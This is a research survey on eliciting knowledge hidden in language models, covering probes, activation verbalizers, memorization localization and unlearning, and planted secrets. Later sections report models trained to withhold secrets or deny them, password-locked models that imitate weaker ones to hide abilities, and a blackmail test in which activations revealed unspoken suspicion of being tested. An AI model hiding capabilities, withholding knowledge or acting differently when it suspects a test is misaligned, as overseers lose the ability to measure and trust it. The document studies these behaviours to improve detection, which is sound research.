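Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models hold more factual knowledge than their output shows. (Gekhman also led the later study of how reasoning helps recall.) They measure knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method S ranks right answers above plausible wrong ones. If A is the set of right answers to a question and W the set of wrong ones, then

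K = (number of pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)) / (|A| × |W|)

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "correct" when prompted to judge a proposed answer. Their internal score comes from a linear probe. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

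One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's scores for six candidate answers were:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
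| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

"Volvo" outranks three of the four wrong answers on generation probability and "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so three of the eight pairs are in the right order. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. But K measures only the order of the scores, not their size. The probe gives "Volvo" a probability of only 0.080 and no answer a probability above one half, so it would reject all six if it had to accept or reject each one.

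The full experiment used about 1,700 questions for each of three models. The questions were about who someone's spouse is, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model grade them. They added the database's answer if it wasn't among the samples. The probe's K was higher than the best external score's for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, equivalent to the probe ranking 70 percent of pairs correctly when the external score ranks 50 percent correctly. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B, 48 percent for Mistral 7B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5 percent for Qwen3-32B.

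For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. In about one in six of these cases (9 percent of all questions), the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Random ranking would rarely do so well, because there were many wrong candidates. The graded answers about spouses alone included more than 300,000.

### What could explain the gap

The probe trained on labeled answers to 2,000 questions, while the external scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues therefore made sure that the training questions gave no information about the people and products in the test. They also trained classifiers on the words of the questions and answers, without using the model's inner layers. On balanced test examples, where guessing gets 50 percent right, these classifiers got 49 to 51 percent and the probe got 64 percent. So the probe didn't simply learn the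 facts from its training data.

The labels may still have helped in another way, by training the probe to use the most reliable signals. A fairer comparison would use the same 2,000 questions to choose the best prompt for asking the model to judge an answer. Gekhman and colleagues did not optimize their prompts, and they acknowledge that a better instruction might improve the answers considerably. They also used one wording per question and no reasoning. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they could test only three. The gap they measured would grow with a better probe and shrink with a better prompt.

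The choice of examples could also matter. The right answers in the probe's training data, and those the researchers added to the test, matched the database's wording, while the wrong answers came from the model. The probe might have learned to prefer names in the database's style, although the classifiers trained on words would probably have picked up any obvious difference. The researchers could settle this by adding someone else's spouse from the same database to the candidates and counting how often the probe ranks that name first, but the paper doesn't include this test.

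Recognizing an answer is also easier than producing it. To score "Volvo Buses", the researchers put the name into the model's input. As with multiple-choice questions, seeing the answer may help the model recall a fact that it has stored only in the reverse direction. This can't explain why the probe does better than the model's own judgments, because the model also sees the proposed answer when it makes those judgments. But it does mean that in the 9 percent of cases, the results show only that the model's activations distinguish the right answer once someone supplies it, not that they contain the answer when the model has only the question.

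The probe was also weak in absolute terms at identifying correct answers. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 percent of the questions correctly, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 percent. Choosing a correct sample whenever there was one would have raised it to 44.3 percent, so the probe's top-scored sample was correct for only about half of the questions that had a correct answer among the samples.

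### Reading information or learning it

Before researchers used probes on facts, they worried that a probe might learn a task itself rather than reveal what the network had stored. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict grammatical categories such as noun and verb. As a control, they assigned each word a random category and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network could not have stored these categories, because the researchers invented them afterwards, so the probe had to learn them itself. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control. Linear probes did this better than more complex probes, which were good at memorizing the random categories.

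A control task can't fix a problem with the labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the footage looks normal, though the AI's activations may reflect the theft. People could train a "reporter" to answer questions from these activations, using examples they understand. The reporter might learn to translate what the activations represent, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the footage would believe. Both strategies give the same answers whenever people label the examples correctly, so the labels don't determine which one the reporter learns. They give different answers only when people are wrong, which is when the reporter would be most useful.

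Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and trained a probe to give them consistent probabilities p₊ and p₋. The probe minimizes

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities close to 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

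Many properties other than truth divide statements into two consistent groups. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe satisfies the conditions perfectly. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts, the method often found a probe that detected the added word instead of the answer. So consistency alone doesn't show that a probe has found what the model stores about the truth.

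A related weakness of labeled probes is that they may not work well on datasets they weren't trained on. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found this with probes trained to detect errors, and concludes that models encode truthfulness in several ways rather than in one universal form. The probe in Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* was trained and tested on the same four types of question, so its results don't show that it would work on other types. Both papers report cases in which a model seems to encode the right answer but consistently gives a wrong one.

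Some probes mainly detect easy questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to predict, from a question alone, whether the model would answer it correctly. Probes trained on a different model's activations usually worked about as well, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes using a model's own activations did about 5 percent better for facts and no better for mathematics. The factual result is modest evidence that activations carry information about the model's own memory. Gekhman and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they compare answers to the same question, so its difficulty can't affect the ranking.

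### Answers lost at the last step

Even when a probe reads real information from a model's activations, a simpler method may find it in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from stated premises. Half did, and a single edit had made each of the others invalid. The model answered "yes" every time. Yet a probe had an AUC of 0.964 on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data. AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

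The output probabilities contained most of this information. "Yes" was always more probable than "no", but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. This margin alone distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Raising the cutoff for a "yes" increased accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, as did putting four worked examples in the prompt. With reasoning, accuracy reached 90.2 percent. In the larger 4B model, the margin was almost as accurate as the probe, with an AUC of 0.979 compared to 0.989.

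A badly placed cutoff can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because moving it doesn't change the order of the answers. The comparable gap for the logic problems, between the two AUCs, is much smaller than most of the gaps they found. But the premises of a logic problem are in the prompt, whereas a model has to recall a book's author from its weights. The logic results are therefore a good reason to check output probabilities before claiming hidden knowledge, but weak evidence that the gap for facts would disappear.

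Villuri and colleagues also show how a probe can use cues unrelated to the task. A probe still had an AUC of 0.817 with the premises removed, apparently because many invalid conclusions were implausible on their own. In another experiment, the models wrote their own conclusions, and many of the wrong ones were fragments. Ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

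A model can still give a wrong answer when a probe can read the right one from its activations. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option that the model would choose. Both could be read from the activations, and they often differed. Villuri and colleagues found a little evidence of this too. Their probe was right on 63.4 percent of the 82 logic problems that the 4B model got wrong.

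### Putting activations into words

A probe can predict only the property it was trained to predict. Newer methods use a language model, called a verbalizer, to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Patchscopes, an early example, inserts an activation into a model's processing of a prompt and lets the model continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) also inserts activations, but it fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

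Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to a wider range of training tasks. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the second layer a program adds the recorded activation v to the placeholder's own activation h:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts and predict the words before or after the recorded tokens.

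Natural language autoencoders need no questions with known answers for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together at Anthropic. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from the description. Training reduces the average error

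|h − R(z)|²

Both models first learned from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. By the end of training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the description contains anything beyond the input text. The reconstructor is a copy of the early and middle layers of the model under study, so if the verbalizer repeated the text, the reconstructor could in principle compute almost the same activation from it.

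### Where the description comes from

A verbalizer can produce a correct answer without finding it in the activation, by recovering the input text from the activation and then answering from its own knowledge. For example, if an activation comes from a sentence about the United States and the verbalizer names the dollar as the currency, the model under study may not have recalled the currency at all.

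Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used questions from earlier work to test LIT and Patchscopes, two methods for putting a model's activations into words. Llama 3.1 8B got 64 percent right on average with LIT, 38 percent with Patchscopes, and 64 percent when it saw only the text. When they trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT on most of the tasks. Because the text alone is enough to match LIT's accuracy, these questions can't show whether a verbalizer reads what the other model has recalled.

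Li and colleagues next fine-tuned a model on invented people, so that it had facts the verbalizer lacked. When the facts fit stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT gave the right country 72 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 3 percent when the facts were shuffled among the people, and to zero when the countries were invented. On the shuffled facts, the verbalizer was more likely to give the stereotypical answer than the one the model had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

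Zero accuracy shows that these methods failed to bring out the facts, but the model's activations may still have contained them. Li and colleagues took activations from the first 15 layers, and the model may recall such facts in later layers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes between what an activation represents and what an oracle can put into words. In the opposite test, Li and colleagues gave the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the model under study. With LIT, the verbalizer still got 12 to 45 percent of the answers right. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but none could have come from the other model's memory.

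Karvonen and colleagues report a more positive result. They trained their oracles only on activations from the original model, but the oracles could recover biographical facts that other versions of the model had learned through fine-tuning. The facts were not in the input text, and the oracles had not learned them. If the facts can't be guessed from the names, this is better evidence that oracles read information from activations than a correct answer about the dollar is.

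Oracles still give fabricated or vague answers. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced both problems with better training data and activations from several layers, but further training on specific tasks did not make the oracles better than linear probes. On a test for flattery, one oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no", even though its output probabilities distinguished the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.83. Villuri and colleagues had found the same fault in a small model.

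Changing an activation is another way to test a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, but that kind of explanation fits a second test less well. In that test, they changed a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model chose odd numbers more often, although the edit did not name those numbers.

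These experiments support the general theme of a description but not every statement in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false details about the input, such as the name of a king who did not appear in it. Broad themes and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more reliable than details.

The researchers also used the descriptions to look for unspoken suspicion that a conversation was a test. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations described the scenario as "constructed". Descriptions that indicated suspicion were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common after the researchers made the tests more realistic. A verbalizer that reconstructed the text and then classified that text as a likely test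 would produce the same pattern. The rate of these descriptions also changed as expected when the researchers altered the activations directly, which is better evidence that the verbalizer was reading the activations.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model saw either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from reading the text. Across 32 ways of wording the request, it was almost always more accurate with the descriptions. If the verbalizer had only recovered the text, the descriptions should not have been more useful than the text.

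However, the verbalizer may have learned to notice these attributes during its own training, which began with supervised examples. One way to test this would be to train Qwen3-8B to write similar descriptions directly from the text. If those descriptions worked equally well, the advantage would come from the training and not from the activations. The text did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate from the text alone.

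All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop such information when other details help the reconstructor more.

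## What form does memorized text take inside the network?

A model that recites a page of a novel may store that page in a specific part of its weights, where researchers could find and delete it. Or it may rebuild the page token by token, using the components that produce all its other prose plus many small adjustments spread across the weights. The model could be equally likely to produce the page in both cases, but extraction would mean different things. In the second case, the model has not stored every word it recites, since it could have predicted some of them anyway. Blocking one prompt may also leave other ways to extract the text, and removing the text may damage other abilities.

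Different claims about where a memorized passage is located in a network require different evidence. Information about the passage is present in the weights if training on the passage made that passage more probable under the model, which a matched comparison can show. The information is decodable if some procedure can read it from the network, as probes do with answers. The model uses a component to recite the passage if changing that component changes the recitation. Only an intervention can show this, and the component still may not contain the text, because damaging the part of the network that responds to the passage's opening words would also stop the recitation.

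### Early searches for a location

Each layer of a language model has two main kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A block called the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) searched these components in the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million weights. They found 442 paragraphs for which the model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the last 50 exactly. They then replaced the tokens of each prefix one at a time with random ones. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing "email" cut the match from 50 tokens to 5, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. The altered continuations were mostly still grammatical.

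To find the weights involved, the researchers computed gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each weight would alter the probability of a paragraph. The gradients for memorized paragraphs were more concentrated in the lower layers than those for other paragraphs. Fine-tuning only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients made the model stop reciting, and affected other text less than fine-tuning all the weights did. Fine-tuning a random 0.1 percent did not work.

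One attention head in a low layer stood out, and it attended mostly to the rarest words in the prefix. Stoehr and colleagues speculate that the model uses a paragraph's rare words to identify it and look up the rest. If so, the head helps find the text but does not necessarily store it.

### Swapping states between two models

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argued against the idea that memorized text is stored in a specific location. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model, one on the original data and the other on the same data with a few new passages inserted repeatedly. The first copy approximates what the second would have been without those passages.

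The first model also correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the second model recited, so the second model didn't need anything from the passages to produce those tokens.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the activation at a single token of the prefix with one from random text. If a later token stayed the same after every replacement, they concluded that it didn't depend on the prefix. Many recited tokens stayed the same, and these often depended on nearby grammar instead, as a closing parenthesis depends on an opening one. But replacing one activation at a time can miss information that several activations carry, so the test probably understates how much the recitation depends on the prefix.

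In another experiment, Huang and colleagues transferred activations from the model that had memorized a passage into the one that had never seen it. The second model then often produced the next one or two tokens of the passage, but almost never the next four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers also worked when the receiving model's own attention or MLP performed the next processing step. In a few low-layer components, only about 30 percent did, which suggests that these components hold more of the memorized information.

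The transfers show that a token or two can be decoded from an activation, and they are evidence against one activation holding the whole passage. They are weaker evidence against the passage being stored in a specific location in the weights, because if a model looks up each token in particular weights, a receiving model without those weights would also fail after a token or two.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether unlearning methods, including that of Stoehr and colleagues, remove memorized text. After unlearning with Stoehr and colleagues' method, GPT-Neo matched an average of 23 tokens of a passage when given the original prompt. The average rose to 36 tokens with the best of many prompts that started or stopped at a different point, and to 34 with the best of those that replaced a word with a similar one. Some of the prompts that started or stopped elsewhere supplied part of the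 continuation, but those with a replaced word did not. The fine-tuned model could therefore still produce text that the original prompt no longer elicited.

### Removing directions with low curvature

Later work looked for directions in the space of weights, meaning combinations of many weights that change together. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted directions by how strongly the model's predictions react when the weights move along them. For a small change δ to the weights, the change in predictions is approximately

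½ δᵀFδ, with F = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

Each of the matrices F₁ to F_N describes the sensitivity for one of N pieces of text. A direction has high curvature if moving along it changes predictions a lot.

For a single memorized text, some directions have very high curvature, because a slight change along them destroys the exact wording. But these directions differ from text to text. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 50 for one text and zero for 999 others. Its average curvature is 0.05. A direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 texts averages 1, which is 20 times as high. Averaging over many texts therefore makes the directions that matter for reciting particular texts look flat compared with those used for text in general.

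Computing F for a large model is impossible in practice, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, estimated each component's average curvature from about 20 million tokens, and kept the most curved ones until these accounted for 60 percent of the total. They set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The edit had very different effects on different tasks:

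| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 3% |
| Completing famous quotations | 16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit did the most damage to rare types of facts. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

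The researchers used examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit, but the edit did not target particular passages. For comparison, they tried a method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to remove. It suppressed passages similar to those on the list almost as well as the edit did, but the model still completed 60 percent of the quotations, which were not on the list. So reciting many different texts seems to use a common set of low-curvature directions, though in a different way for each text.

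The edit also impaired arithmetic, so these directions hold more than memorized text. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums, or that exact calculation may need specialized directions that few other tasks use. The model also got worse at predicting text in general, with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rising from 19.0 to 22.8. Using curvature may not be essential, since an edit that kept only the largest components of the weight matrices worked about as well on the 7B model, though less well on quotations in a 1B model.

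The recitation tests also used only greedy decoding, so they don't measure how probable the passages still are in the edited model. Starting or stopping the prompts at other points raised the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, and Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed the text.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the curvature account in networks small enough that they could compute F exactly for each layer. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. When they kept only about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, the network classified ordinary pictures almost as well as before but got fewer than 30 percent of the noise images right. In the last layer, they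 could not separate performance on ordinary pictures from performance on noise images, however many directions they kept.

The result also depended on the data used to compute F. In a version where some pictures were mislabeled, the most curved directions across the whole network favored the true labels when the researchers computed F from only the correctly labeled pictures. This separation broke down when they included the mislabeled ones. Low curvature therefore doesn't always indicate memorized content. Bernstein and colleagues add that the method can't delete chosen items.

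### Components that many passages share

In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding a small set of responsible weights. They estimated how much each weight in Pythia models had contributed to learning a sample of memorized passages. The contributions were spread across the model but peaked in the lower layers. They then set the most influential weights to zero, except those that represent input tokens. In Pythia 1B, zeroing at most about 0.002 percent of the weights stopped the model from reproducing any of the sampled passages, with little effect on the probability of other text. In models of up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head was enough.

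This is strong evidence that the models use those weights when they recite, but it doesn't show that the weights contain the passages. The same head served many unrelated texts, and Eichin and colleagues describe it as part of a shared mechanism that forms early in training. Disabling a head that helps start or guide recitation, without storing the text, would have the same effect. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) found that some sets of components could both start a recitation and keep it going, while others could only keep it going.

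Interventions on other parts of the network also reduce recitation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses it. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes an earlier study that reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers. These interventions can't all have targeted the one place that holds the text, but they could all work if recitation depends on a chain of components, because disabling any component would stop it.

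Eichin and colleagues also used a strict measure, counting a passage as memorized only if the model completed 32 tokens exactly. Before any intervention, 10 to 20 percent of the passages on a published list of memorized text failed this test, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Each failure involved only a few wrong tokens. As with the curvature edit, a model that stops reciting a passage exactly may still store the information.

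Checking whether a method has found the right weights requires knowing where the information is. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that checking one search method against another would be circular, because the two could agree and both be wrong. They instead planted personal details of invented people in two OLMo models, letting each group of details change only a random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Current unlearning methods made the models stop giving the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details could often be brought back. When the researchers told a simple unlearning method which weights to change, it removed the details much more reliably. Ordinary training wouldn't scatter information over a random set of weights, so the methods might search better in ordinary models. But in this test, stopping a model from giving the details didn't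 show that a method had found the right weights.

### Training that confines memorization

Another approach is to decide during training where memorized text will be stored. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) first shows why removing it afterwards is hard. The researchers trained models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times, or on random strings repeated as often. Removing the stories damaged the model more than removing the strings, apparently because the model reproduces natural text with components that it also uses for other text.

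When repeated stories could change only certain neurons, and all other text only the rest, the model learned less from the data. Removing the neurons reserved for the stories made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. Ghosal and colleagues instead let every text train a shared set of neurons and a fixed selection from a second set, called sinks. Training on other texts constantly disturbs what the shared neurons learn about a story's wording, but it disturbs that story's sinks less often, so the wording builds up there. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between how well the model predicted repeated stories and new ones, without making it worse at predicting new ones.

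*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extended this to about 6 million Wikipedia articles in a model with 1 billion weights. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. Switching off one article's sinks and switching on those of the most similar article removed most facts that appeared only in the first article, while facts that appeared in several articles remained. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the first article.

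With its sinks on, this model did about as well on facts from single articles as an ordinary model of the same size. Suppose both models also gave a 50-token passage from one article a probability of 35 percent, so that an extraction test could not distinguish them. Switching off the article's sinks in the first model might reduce that probability to 10⁻²⁵ while leaving most other text unaffected. The ordinary model has no comparable switch for a single article. Disabling a shared attention head might keep it from producing the passage, but would also keep it from producing many others. Each sink neuron in the first model is used for about 75,000 articles, and only the combination of sinks is specific to one article.

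The sinks also show that information can be present when every ordinary test fails to find it. Ghosal and colleagues trained another model on web text and the seven *Harry Potter* books, with sinks for the books. With the sinks off, the model predicted the books no better than a model that had never seen them. Optimized prompts brought out no more of the text, and fine-tuning on part of the books did not help it learn the rest any faster. By contrast, ten steps of fine-tuning undid a standard unlearning method in an ordinary model. But switching the sinks off changes no weights, so the information was still in the network, and anyone could use it by switching them back on.

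## Do elicitation methods find knowledge that was planted on purpose?

Ghosal and colleagues knew that the *Harry Potter* text was still in their network because they had put it there. With an ordinary model, researchers can't be sure whether a failure means the information is missing or whether a success was a lucky guess. Planting a secret removes much of this uncertainty, because researchers know the answer and can count how often a method misses it. They can also run the method on a copy of the model without the secret, where any success is a false positive.

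### A word the model never says

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the chat model Gemma 2 9B to play a game based on Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one of 20 secret words without saying it. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but not the word, so the model had to infer it.

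Two of the methods they tested read activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into next-token predictions, as if that layer were the last. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers made ten attempts per model with each method and counted a word as found if at least one attempt was right:

| Method | Secret words found |
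|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| More elaborate prompts | 17.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, before any hints | 15% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, after three rounds of hints | 70% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one candidate per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five candidates per attempt | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one candidate per attempt | 35% |
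| Sparse autoencoder, five candidates per attempt | 55% |

The most successful method needs no access to the network's internals, because the hints reveal the word. The activation methods also had advantages that investigators usually lack. Cywiński and colleagues chose the layer after seeing where secret words tended to appear, and five candidates in each of ten attempts allow up to 50 guesses. The increase from 15 to 70 percent came from changing only the preceding conversation, while the weights and method stayed the same.

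### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, extended the test to three kinds of secret. The first was again a word. The second was the user's gender, which the model had to infer from training answers that fit only a man or only a woman, such as advice on iron intake. The third was an instruction, encoded in Base64 in the prompt, that the model followed but didn't reveal. The researchers trained all the models to deny or withhold the secret when asked.

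They first checked that the models had learned the secrets. For example, they gave the gender models multiple-choice questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well on such tasks as models that had not been trained on the secret but had it in the prompt.

A smaller model, the auditor, then had to name the secret from a single exchange and the output of one elicitation method. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, where the score measures how close the best guess came. These are the scores when the user asked for the secret directly:

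| Added information | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Logit lens | 4.1% | 21.4% | 66.2% |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8% | 52.2% | 57.9% |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1.4% | 26.3% | 87.0% |
| Output after adding noise to the activations | 1.4% | 16.8% | 57.1% |
| Continuation of a reply begun by the auditor | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
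| Text the model wrote in the user's role | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |

Guessing the gender at random scores 50 percent. A method that always produces the same gender also scores 50 percent, because the results average over models for male and female users. Scores above 95 percent are therefore strong evidence that the gender came from the trained model. The high scores for the instruction are weak evidence of latent knowledge, because the instruction is in the prompt. The weights supply only the ability to decode it, which the original model already partly had.

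Which secrets are easiest to find depends on the method used to read the activations. Feature descriptions work best for gender and hardly at all for the word, while similar tokens work best for the instruction and worst for gender. Results also depend on how the reply is started. In preliminary tests on the gender models, ten ways of starting it had success rates from 44.6 to 88.0 percent. Testing only the worst one would have shown no sign of a secret.

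The models could have known the word despite the low scores for it. When the user asked for a hint instead of the word, the auditor was right 42.1 percent of the time from the hint alone and 84.0 percent with the logit lens. With logit-lens readings from an untrained Gemma, the score fell to 19.4 percent, so the useful signal came from the planting. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct request without using the word, so its activations may not contain the word at that moment even though its weights do.

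Their training may also have suppressed a specific token. For the model whose word was "gold", starting the reply rarely produced "gold" in English. The method worked much more often when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

Researchers have since used the models as a benchmark for other methods. Karvonen and colleagues report that their activation oracles, which describe activations in words, did better than earlier activation-reading methods on all three secrets. The improvement was sometimes small, such as 59 percent compared with 52 percent for the encoded instruction.

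### Testing every prompt on a list

A test can miss a secret because it uses too few prompts. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how often this happens. They planted invented 16-character codes in two Qwen3 models and trained the models to refuse requests for them. For each of 48 combinations of a code and a trained model, they then ran all 4,096 prompts that a fixed set of phrases could form.

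At least one prompt brought out the code in 30 of the 48 cases, and none did in 16 comparison cases with untrained models. A random sample of 256 of the prompts would have missed the code in an average of 41 percent of the 30 successful cases. In 13 of the 30, seven prompts or fewer worked. When only one works, a random sample of 256 misses it 94 percent of the time.

Failure on all 4,096 prompts doesn't show that the models in the other 18 cases lacked the codes. A separate search that could use other prompts recovered a code from a model that had not produced it on any of the 4,096. But Feng and Stiller did not check independently whether the models in these 18 cases had stored the codes, so the planting may have failed in some of them.

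### Abilities that need a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid an ability instead of a fact. They trained models to do a task well if the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A version of DeepSeek 7B, for example, wrote good programs with the password and imitated the poor ones of Pythia 1B without it. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there, then test whether a method can bring it out without the password.

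Fine-tuning worked well. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single correct example often restored most of the hidden performance. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example carries less information. Training on one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

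Examples from a weaker model restored less of the locked ability, however many there were. Without examples, the researchers could reward correct answers instead, but this worked poorly when the locked model almost never produced one. Even fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly improved performance on two of four tasks, so part of the recovery may come from disrupting the lock rather than from the examples' content.

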